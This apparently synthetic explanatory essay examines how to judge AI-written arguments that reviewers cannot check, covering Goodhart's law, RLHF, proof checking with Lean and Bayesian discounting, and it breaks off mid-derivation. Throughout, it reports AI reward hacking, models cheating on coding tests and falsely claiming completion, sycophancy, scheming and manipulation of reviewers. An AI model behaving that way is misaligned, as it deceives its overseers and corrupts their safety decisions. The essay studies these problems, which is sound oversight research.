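# How to judge an AI argument that people cannot check: Goodhart's law and the limits of persuasion

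## Why a convincing argument may not be a correct one

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work their supervisors cannot reliably judge. In a central case, an AI argues for a conclusion, and a judge who knows less than the AI, either a person or a weaker AI, must decide whether the argument is correct. A judge who cannot follow the main steps still forms an impression of how convincing the argument is, and this impression serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for correctness. According to Goodhart's law, a principle from monetary economics, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize for the measure.

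Suppose a laboratory has trained a new model and must decide whether to deploy it. It asks its current AI for a ten-page argument that the new model is safe to deploy. The reviewers find the argument convincing but cannot check its main steps. One step depends on an interpretation of the new model's internal computations that no human has worked through, and another reduces several hundred experiments to a single probability.

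*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps write the safety assessment for the next, with humans delegating more of the work each time. The assessment estimates how likely it is that the next model is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Real laboratories are not far from this. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated researchers, built on its model Claude Opus 4.8, that search the literature, propose a fix for one kind of misbehavior, train a target model for about half an hour and try again. Anthropic regards that work as comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. The safety assessment has no such benchmark. A laboratory cannot let a possibly dangerous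 model have the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would, so the evidence comes from indirect tests, and somebody has to judge how much those tests show.

### Three explanations for the same ten pages

A convincing argument from an AI may be correct, it may contain an honest mistake, or the AI may be using it to manipulate readers. A reviewer who cannot check the steps cannot tell these cases apart from the text alone.

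A single finding can contain an honest mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer may not think to look for it. The overall conclusion can also be wrong even when every finding is sound. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that the new model is safe, and each has a 30 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten mislead together about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 30 percent chance of being false, they fail together 30 percent of the time, and the reviewers may not know that the papers share it.

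Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it is. For a judge's purposes, manipulation means causing a belief by means that would work equally well if the claim were false, with the aim of causing that belief. The aim distinguishes manipulation from honest error. Manipulation is worthless as evidence because its means would work whether or not the claim was true. Suppose the reviewers gave the model a 60 percent chance of being safe before they read anything. If the ten pages would have persuaded them just as easily if the model were dangerous, being persuaded should leave their estimate at 60 percent.

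Several of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) are close to this definition. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Michael Klenk requires only that the manipulator disregard whether a method reveals reasons to the target. Claudia Mills has a stricter condition, that the manipulator knows the reasons offered are bad. The difference matters for AI because a system that has learned to win people over may never distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Mills would not count such a system as a manipulator, but Klenk would, and so does the definition above, provided the system aims to produce the belief. The definition also covers an AI that believes, even correctly, that the model is safe but persuades the reviewers by flattering them.

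Intent is hard to establish because people disagree about whether an AI has aims at all. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four axes of manipulation, beside incentives, covertness and harm. Incentives are easier to investigate. A system whose reward depends on what people do, and which can easily influence them, will often have an incentive to change them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants and found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behavior. A reviewer who counted such cues in the ten pages would therefore learn little about how much the pages had swayed them.

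Honest error and manipulation also call for different remedies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates the problem of evaluating the research that AIs produce from that of preventing AIs from scheming to undermine it. If a laboratory could prove that its AI was not scheming, that would address much of the worry about manipulation but would not reduce the AI's honest mistakes.

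### How training comes to favor what convinces

A mistaken argument can be persuasive without anyone intending it. It is enough that the process behind the argument favored persuasive ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in the training of language models, is a process of this kind. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) laid out the loop:

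1. The model produces outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusts it toward outputs with a high predicted score.
2. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Its predictions supply the scores for step 1.

Training on human preferences rewards what raters prefer without checking it against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of anyone's opinion. Often this does no harm. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, reported that about 900 human choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people can recognize by sight. But another robot, trained to grasp an object, learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. This is reward hacking, which means gaining a high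 training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The robot need not have intended to deceive anyone. Raters preferred the movement because it looked like grasping on camera, and training reinforced it. The developers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let the raters judge depth.

Reviewers of a technical argument seldom have a cue like that. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run, so they can only reward code that looks as if it will.

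Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training enlarges a bias in the raters' choices. Their main subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the core result covers any trait of an output. In the most widely used reward model, the probability that raters prefer output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

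where r is the score. A gap of one point thus corresponds to raters choosing A 73 percent of the time. Training, in an idealized form, then multiplies the model's original probability of giving each output by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The number β expresses how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

The same calculation applies to safety arguments. Suppose 20 percent of a model's drafts gloss over a gap in the reasoning and 80 percent admit it. Raters who cannot see the gap prefer the smoother draft in 73 percent of comparisons. If nothing else affects the score, the share of drafts that gloss over the gap rises from 20 to 65 percent at β = 2 and to 93 percent at β = 4. At β = 4, the raters' moderate preference has led nearly all drafts to gloss over the gap, without any improvement in the reasoning.

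Training amplifies a bias already in the learned scores rather than creating one, so raters who reliably preferred the honest draft would push the model toward honesty. A model that almost never glosses over gaps in its arguments will also change very little. But in their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that scores often favored agreement over correction, and that this bias changed the model's behavior in every configuration they considered.

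Training a model on human ratings removes the mistakes that raters notice and mark down, but leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that errors in AI-written research will concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, raised a related worry that having a model write an argument and a human check whether it looks good works only if human reasoning is close to infallible. Bowman added that there may be kinds of argument on which people keep making mistakes however much training they get.

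Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also write to please their reviewers, and that science has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and later experiment and theory corrected them. But that kind of correction takes time and tolerates failures along the way, and a laboratory that deploys a dangerous model because of a bad argument may not get a second attempt. Many errors of current models are still fairly easy to catch. The paper cites developers' own tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 percent of samples. The tester knows in advance that any claim to have finished an impossible task is false, but nobody has such knowledge about the ten pages.

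### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on auditing universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions leave open how the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. It considers a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal directly, so keeps only options that score above some threshold on a proxy. Raising the threshold is one way to increase selection pressure, or how hard someone has searched or trained for a high score.

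In regressional Goodhart, the highest scorers owe part of their score to error, so they are on average worse than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. If the laboratory's AI wrote fifty drafts and someone kept the most convincing, that draft probably owes some of its appeal to lucky phrasing. Under suitable assumptions, a judge can calculate how much to discount the draft's appeal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

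Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores arise in unfamiliar conditions, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule that reliably predicts storm damage from its readings in ordinary weather can fail in a hurricane. Reviewers learned what a good argument looks like from the work of human colleagues, and an argument far more persuasive than anything those colleagues wrote falls outside that experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that when the search for convincing arguments is strong enough, the most convincing ones are the least reliable.

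Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher raises everyone's grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version that applies to AI answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

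Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, with its own aims, that exploits the proxy because others rely on it. The usual example, possibly a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who acts. A teacher who changes grades produces a causal failure if she is also the person using them to measure learning, and an adversarial one if she is working for a bonus that depends on them. A manipulative AI is an adversarial case, while an honest but mistaken one can arise through any of the other three mechanisms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure the adversarial form because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for models capable of them.

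### What a judge has to ask

The reviewers can take their questions in an order that begins with the one whose answer could make the rest unnecessary.

1. Can anyone check the claim? Where an experiment or a proof checker can settle a step, it no longer matters how persuasive the prose was.
2. How did this argument come to be the one on the table? A single draft written on request differs from the best of fifty, and a model trained on reviewers' approval has been through a selection of its own before it writes a word.
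3. How hard was the search? A mild search leaves convincingness as weakened evidence. After a very strong one, it may be a reason for suspicion.
4. What does the judge know about the arguer? Its record on questions where the ground truth later came out is relevant, and so is anything that bears on its aims.
5. Who has argued against it? Ten pages that a capable opponent with the same knowledge tried and failed to break deserve more credit than ten pages that only the reviewers have read.

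## Sorting claims by how they can be checked

An argument that nobody can follow in full may still contain claims that somebody can test. The reviewers of the ten-page safety argument cannot work through its interpretation of the new model's internal computations, but they can rerun some of its experiments, and a computer can redo its arithmetic. They should therefore start by identifying what kind of check exists for each claim. The table lists five kinds, starting with the one whose verdict depends least on whether the judge finds the argument convincing.

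| Kind of check | What decides the matter | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable proof | A program tests every logical step | The formal statement may not mean what the English claim means |
| Experiment | A result that others can reproduce | The experiment may measure something other than what people think |
| Prediction that will come due | Later events | The decision may not be able to wait |
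| Expert reading | The judgment of people who know the field | Experts may all miss the same flaw |
| No agreed test | Nothing that all sides accept | People may never find out whether they were right |

The order is a rule of thumb, since a careful expert's judgment can be better evidence than a badly designed experiment. Predictions often can't be checked in time. If the ten pages imply that the new model will not cheat on coding tasks, the laboratory can give it coding tasks for a month and count how often it cheats. But if they imply that the model will never try to escape its developers' control, the reviewers cannot confirm that prediction before deployment.

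Experts who check arguments by reading them sometimes miss errors, even in mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem, which holds that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem is true, and a computer has now checked another proof of it line by line.

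### What a proof checker settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this involves so many steps, software does the checking. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel, the core of the program, accepts the proof only if every step follows. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can verify every result themselves.

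Translating a proof into code used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor, according to Hales. AI systems now do the translating. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had generated in 11 days.

The largest test of such checking came the next month, on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported an average of about three hours of computing per result on its ChatGPT Pro service. No group of experts could read that many manuscripts quickly. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*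 (2026) reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A sign error is easy to overlook in a long proof, but Lean's kernel will reject a step that depends on one. It doesn't matter how the proof was produced. The model might have written a thousand drafts, or learned in training to write in a style that referees like, but neither would get a false step past the kernel.

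What the kernel cannot do is compare the formal statement with the English one. Xena gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and a careless programmer might write it in Lean as follows:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts zero as a natural number. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement, though nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If the programmer wrote conditions that no numbers satisfy, such as n ≥ 3 together with n < 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof that shows nothing about Fermat's equation.

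How much this matters depends on the length of the statement. One paper in the OpenAI release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which human experts have checked. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) concludes that this leaves little room for rigging. A reader who knows Lean can check the nine lines quickly and rely on the software to check the proof.

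The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, is at the other extreme. Mathlib lacks several definitions needed to state it, so one proposed formal statement, without any proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, raises the same difficulty for a finished proof. The company Axiom formalized it in 2026, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

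The same project shows how much a proof checker can add to expert reading. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in one of the proof's published arguments and had to take another route.

Of the 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" might well have assumed that it proved the conjecture. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet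 confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena said that nobody had still done such checks systematically, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

A smaller problem is that someone has to run the code. The 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem exhausted the memory of the first computer on which Xena's author tried them, and Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean also had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. More computers and a second checker can reduce these ordinary engineering problems, but a person still has to judge whether a statement means what people take it to mean.

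### Whether checking is easier than producing

Most claims in a safety argument have no formal proof, so much depends on whether judges can check work they could not have produced. Computer science has a simple model of this in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, finding the prime factors of 221 takes some searching, but checking the answer 13 × 17 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists generally expect that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

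Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, thinks most intellectual work is like this. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Christiano answered that this does not fit experience in research and development, where work in almost every field is much easier to verify than to produce. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that they could not have come up with. Building a quantum computer is very hard, but a customer can test one by running programs on it. Christiano expects the same of philosophy papers and alignment proposals, but grants that the evidence there is less objective.

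These examples show that people can delegate work they could not do themselves. But most of them include a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as running the program or making the measurement, so they are better evidence about the upper rows of the table than about the lower ones.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth regards this as his main disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) uses household goods to explain why. Thorough research into a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator will usually reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. The owner did not know what to look for and never noticed them, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

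One commenter replied that closer study of a popular product more often reveals merits than flaws, and that a shopper with an hour to spend does not need the best refrigerator in the world. That seems fair for refrigerators, since they do keep food cold. But Wentworth's example still shows that a person can use something every day for years and miss a defect. A laboratory that has accepted a safety argument may also have missed a defect, and in its case the defect could be serious.

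Wentworth also gives a counterexample from computer science. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. For example, the program could print a single word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano compares asking for a program that halts to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the request with a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can send it back and ask for a taller one. A judge can likewise refuse any program that does not obviously halt. A judge who accepts only the easy cases can be right about all of them, even though Turing's theorem rules out a judge who gets every case right.

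That works against borderline cases, but Wentworth is concerned about an adversary who would look for a program that seems obviously fine and is not. Christiano would then rely on someone else to point out the trick, because a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it, even though it is very hard to tell whether software has one. Another participant objected that this lets a judge fix reported flaws one at a time but never shows that none are left. Wentworth added that if there were flaws a judge could not recognize even when shown them, people would mostly not notice them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. The two did not settle this, and any procedure in which one AI criticizes another's argument depends on the answer.

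A judge who refuses everything doubtful will also refuse good work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, considers this a less serious mistake than accepting bad work, because a laboratory can use more computing power to generate more proposals. Suppose 5 percent of an AI's proposals are good and the judge accepts one in ten of the good ones. If the judge never accepts a bad one, a thousand proposals yield five acceptances, all good. Now suppose the judge also accepts one in a hundred of the bad ones, a false-acceptance rate of 1 percent. The same thousand proposals then yield five good acceptances and nine or ten bad ones, so about two-thirds of what the judge accepts is bad. Asking for ten thousand proposals would yield more of both kinds but leave that share unchanged.

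Leike argues that RLHF might in principle be enough to train the first AI systems that do useful alignment research, if people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals. Leike thinks people probably cannot do this unaided, and is more hopeful about people who have AI help in finding flaws.

### Counting the proposals that look good

Wentworth's counting argument considers every possible ten-page proposal for aligning an AI, documents much like the reviewers' ten pages. Some of these would look good to a human evaluator, and fewer would also be good. Being good is a complicated additional requirement, and Wentworth's rule of thumb is that each such requirement shrinks the set exponentially. If being good meant meeting twenty independent yes-or-no conditions, and half of the remaining proposals met each one, then only one good-looking proposal in about a million (2²⁰) would be good. Wentworth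 adds that the argument changes little if the evaluator has help.

Christiano replies that the same count applies to human authors. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, nearly all of it is persuasive and bad, which Christiano thinks is only partly true. Authors do not pick at random from the documents that would pass. Christiano finds it more useful to imagine delegating the work to a capable but unscrupulous person and ask what that person could get past a review. If the review is short, fooling the reviewers is clearly easier than doing the work. If it is long and critics who know as much as the author look for flaws, Christiano expects good work to soon become the easier way to pass, though this depends on the kind of work.

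Wentworth distinguishes between proposals written by people and those written by an AI. People can observe some of the thinking that led to their own proposals, and may have reason to trust that thinking even where they cannot check the result. They can also explain it to others, and a whole line of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI may reason so differently from people that faking a human-looking line of thought would be easier for it than following one.

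Christiano and Wentworth still disagree about how much the evaluator's skill matters. The counting argument implies that skill makes little difference until the evaluator is close to perfect. Christiano thinks this is obviously wrong and a sign that the count no longer reflects what is important. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux.

The count shows that searching only for proposals that look good would be very unlikely to turn up a good one by luck. It doesn't give the odds that any particular proposal is good, because those depend on how the author arrived at it. An author who tries to solve the problem and then writes up the solution is not just searching for something that looks good. Christiano's question, how hard it would be to get a bad argument past this particular review, is closer to what a judge needs to know. But the estimate that long reviews favor honest work comes from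 experience with human authors. When the author is an AI that knows more than anyone on the panel, it may be hard to find critics who are as well informed as the author.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, doubts that the reviewers could escape the whole problem by demanding formal proof. Dai thinks people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and of cryptography shows. Formalizing the arguments is very difficult and does not help much, because somebody still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match the ones people care about.

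This is the gap between the Lean statement and the English theorem, in a much harder setting. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best choice by the buyer's own long-term values. A program could confirm every step, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether the assumptions described those values correctly. Mathlib has a definition of the zeta function that mathematicians trust, but it has no definition of a model that is safe to deploy, and whoever wrote one would have to persuade the reviewers that it was right. Formal proof would still help with parts of the ten pages, such as the claim that a probability follows from certain assumptions.

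Christiano answered that recognizing good formal definitions is also easier than inventing them, and that the same holds for ciphers and for attacks on ciphers. Wei Dai replied with the example of AES, a cipher that experts widely regard as secure. He roughly guessed that designing AES took about a tenth as much effort as first discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. Nobody yet knows how to prove that AES is secure. Both may be right. Checking can be easy once a field knows what to check for, but learning that may be most of the work, and alignment research is a younger field than cryptography.

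### Research with and without a test

In the essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides that research by the tools available for evaluating it. Empirical work can be checked with experiments, formal work can be checked with mathematics, and conceptual work is the remainder, where neither helps much. The categories don't depend on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could evaluate it by its mathematics and its predictions.

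This division supports some optimism, because much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging work. Companies that want AI to do science will also have commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate its work. People have a worse record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, which conceptual alignment research resembles more. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without needing major conceptual advances that can't be tested.

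One reader objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual steps. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. The reader argued that the experimenters who got the lower figure had timed how fast the chemical disappeared from the gap between cells and assumed the cells were reabsorbing it, when most of it was drifting away. Repeating the experiments would not have revealed the mistake, because each gives the same result every time. Somebody had to suspect that one of them was not measuring what the experimenters thought it was.

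Carlsmith accepts that this takes conceptual thinking, but points out that researchers could probably test the explanation if an AI suggested it. The reader was more worried about an AI that suggests nothing. A researcher can usually confirm an AI's report that an analysis is missing something, but has no way to check a report that the analysis looks complete. The dispute over security holes was about the same asymmetry. Carlsmith replied that developers face this problem in every science they want to automate, so it gives no special reason for pessimism about alignment unless the AIs are deliberately withholding what they know, which Carlsmith agrees would make things much harder.

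The objection does not refute the division, but it means a single piece of research can fall on both sides of it. The reviewers can rerun a sample of the several hundred experiments behind the ten pages. But even rerunning all of them would not show whether a model's behavior in those experiments indicates how it will behave when the stakes are real, because that is a conceptual question.

### Questions with no agreed test

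Nearly every important claim in philosophy and ethics may be impossible to check. Suppose an AI argues that a society should accept large sacrifices now for the sake of people who will live in a million years. Philosophers or a proof checker could check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But philosophers have no agreed method for deciding whether the premises are true, and no later event will show who was right.

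Wei Dai has worked on this problem under the name of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers do when they try to answer such questions and what would count as doing it well. Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* traces this interest to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, but it was unclear what doing philosophy was or whether AIs would be good at it. Wei Dai reports little progress and wonders why almost nobody else is interested. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Wei Dai about whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future.

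The interview also covered whether the philosophical competence of AI systems must lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can reward a model for code that runs and proofs that Lean accepts, but for a philosophical argument they have only a judge's approval.

Some critics of this work suggest that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, only habits people have picked up, in which case there is nothing to solve. Others want a much narrower project, and worry that people will use an unsolvable problem to justify costly policies such as a pause in AI development. Wei Dai doesn't claim to be certain about most of these questions, but thinks the uncertainty itself leaves a lot of room for risk.

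Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could make progress in it quickly. Superintelligent systems could also devise clever ways to make AI competent at philosophy. And AI could presumably imitate whatever enables people to gain philosophical knowledge. The third reason is the most persuasive, since people do seem to have learned something from two thousand years of philosophy. The first has a drawback, because philosophy also lacks experiments that would expose its mistakes.

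Even if an AI became better at philosophy than any human, people might not be able to tell. Another Forethought interview raised this possibility, and also suggested that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. A judge who rejects strange conclusions will reject some manipulative arguments, but also any conclusion that is strange but true. In mathematics a judge can be that strict, because the laboratory can ask for another proof. In ethics, asking for more arguments until one seems acceptable may only lead the judge back to opinions they already held.

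When readers cannot test an argument, they may consider who or what wrote it instead. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued on these grounds that journals should reject submissions written by AI. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reproduces the core of his argument, which concerns evidence about the quality of evidence. Authorship does not change whether an argument is sound, but readers have limited time and cannot follow every subtlety outside their specialty, so they need some indication of which arguments deserve their attention. Schwitzgebel holds that an expert's choice of words is one such indication, even if an AI had produced exactly the same text. Approving an AI's draft afterwards is a poor substitute for choosing the words, because people tend to let approximate words pass when they read a finished text.

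Several readers thought the conclusion about journals did not follow. Dale Miller argued that when the journal *Ethics* has published a paper, its reviewers have already given strong evidence that the paper is worth reading, so the author's identity adds little. An anonymous logician disagreed, because published papers vary widely in quality and the author has usually thought about the subject far more than any reviewer. Eli Alshanetsky accepted that an expert's choice of words is valuable but saw no public way to verify who had chosen them, so a requirement of human authorship would rest on authors' promises and editors' suspicions.

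Another commenter had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author would eventually make sense and be worth the effort, but did not have that confidence when trying to follow a difficult passage by Claude. Difficulty used to be a weak sign of depth, at least in serious people's work, but readers of AI-written philosophy cannot rely on it.

Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read an AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem, and by analogy its convincing answer to the hard problem of consciousness (why physical processes come with experience at all). Both would surely be worth reading. But mathematicians can check whether the solution is correct without being convinced by its prose, while all anyone knows how to find out about the answer to the hard problem is whether it convinces them.

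## How far to discount an argument chosen for being convincing

Being convinced by an argument one cannot check is still evidence, provided that true claims produce convincing arguments more often than false ones do. The larger that difference, the stronger the evidence. Suppose reviewers give the new model a 20 percent chance of being safe before they read the ten pages. They know from experience that a draft by this AI convinces them 60 percent of the time when its claim is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true, and the drafts for 120 of these convince the reviewers. The other 800 are false, and the drafts for 80 of these convince them too. So 120 of the 200 convincing drafts argue for something true, and a reviewer convinced by a single draft should raise the estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

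Bayes' rule puts this in one line:

odds after = odds before × P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false).

The odds start at 1 to 4. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4. With manipulation, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same.

### The best of twenty drafts

Now suppose the AI writes twenty independent drafts and shows the reviewers only the most convincing one. That draft will convince them if any of the twenty would have. If the claim is true, at least one draft is almost certain to convince them. If the claim is false, all twenty fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the best draft convinces them about 88 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.14, so the reviewers' belief should rise only from 20 to about 22 percent, even if the ten pages they read are the same as before.

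When a judge is harder to fool, an argument can be picked from more drafts and still be good evidence. If each draft for a false claim has only a 0.001 chance of convincing the judge, a convincing argument picked as the best of twenty raises belief to about 93 percent. The table compares both judges as the number of drafts grows.

| Drafts written, with only the best one shown | Belief at a false-acceptance rate of 0.1 per draft | Belief at a false-acceptance rate of 0.001 per draft |
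|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | 38% | 98% |
| 20 | 22% | 93% |
| 100 | 20% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 28% |

Choosing the most convincing of a thousand drafts misleads a careful judge as much as choosing from ten misleads a less careful one. Being careful therefore helps, but an AI can easily write a thousand drafts.

Most of the evidence was in the drafts that the AI threw away. Reviewers who could read all twenty would expect about twelve to convince them if the claim was true and about two if it was false. Seven convincing drafts would raise their belief in the claim to 65 percent, while six would lower it to 12 percent. A laboratory that keeps every draft can show them all to its reviewers, or at least tell the reviewers how many there were.

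Reviewers who don't know how many drafts the AI wrote should be more suspicious than they might expect. Suppose they think one draft and twenty are equally likely, with the answer being 60 percent for one and 22 percent for twenty. The right answer is then 29 percent rather than the average of 41 percent, because a convincing draft is a sign that the AI had many to choose from.

These figures assume that the drafts succeed or fail independently. Drafts by one model usually share habits and mistakes, so twenty of them count as fewer than twenty separate attempts. If they were all copies of one draft, choosing the best would do no harm and belief would stay at 60 percent. But training on human approval has already favored some of those shared habits for their effect on readers. The reviewers therefore need success rates for the current model, because a record from before its latest round of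 training may no longer apply.

### How much belief is enough to act

A judge who thinks a claim is 60 percent likely to be true may still have to reject it. Suppose accepting a true claim gains 1, accepting a false one loses 9, and rejecting either gains and loses nothing. If the claim has probability p of being true, accepting it has an expected gain of p and an expected loss of 9(1 − p), so the judge should accept only if p is above 0.9. In general, if the loss from accepting a false claim is c times the gain from accepting a true one, the threshold is c/(1 + c).

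The single draft's 60 percent is well below the 90 percent threshold. The careful judge's 93 percent is above it, but would not be enough if deploying a dangerous model did 99 times as much harm as deploying a safe one did good, because the threshold would then be 99 percent. Refusing to deploy a safe model can also do harm. If that harm equals the good that deploying it would have done, the original threshold falls from 90 to 82 percent.

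By the same arithmetic, a judge needs a likelihood ratio of 36 to move from 20 to 90 percent confidence. A judge who reads a single draft can reach that ratio with a false-acceptance rate of about one in 60. If the judge sees only the best of twenty drafts, the rate per draft has to be about one in 700.

### How much of a high score is error

Under regressional Goodhart, scores need the same kind of discount. Suppose a laboratory asks its AI for many fixes for a fault, and a judge scores each one by how convincing its write-up seems. Let V be how much better or worse than average a fix really is, and D the error in the judge's impression of it. The score is U = V + D. Assume that V and D are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_D².

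For a fix that scores u, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to

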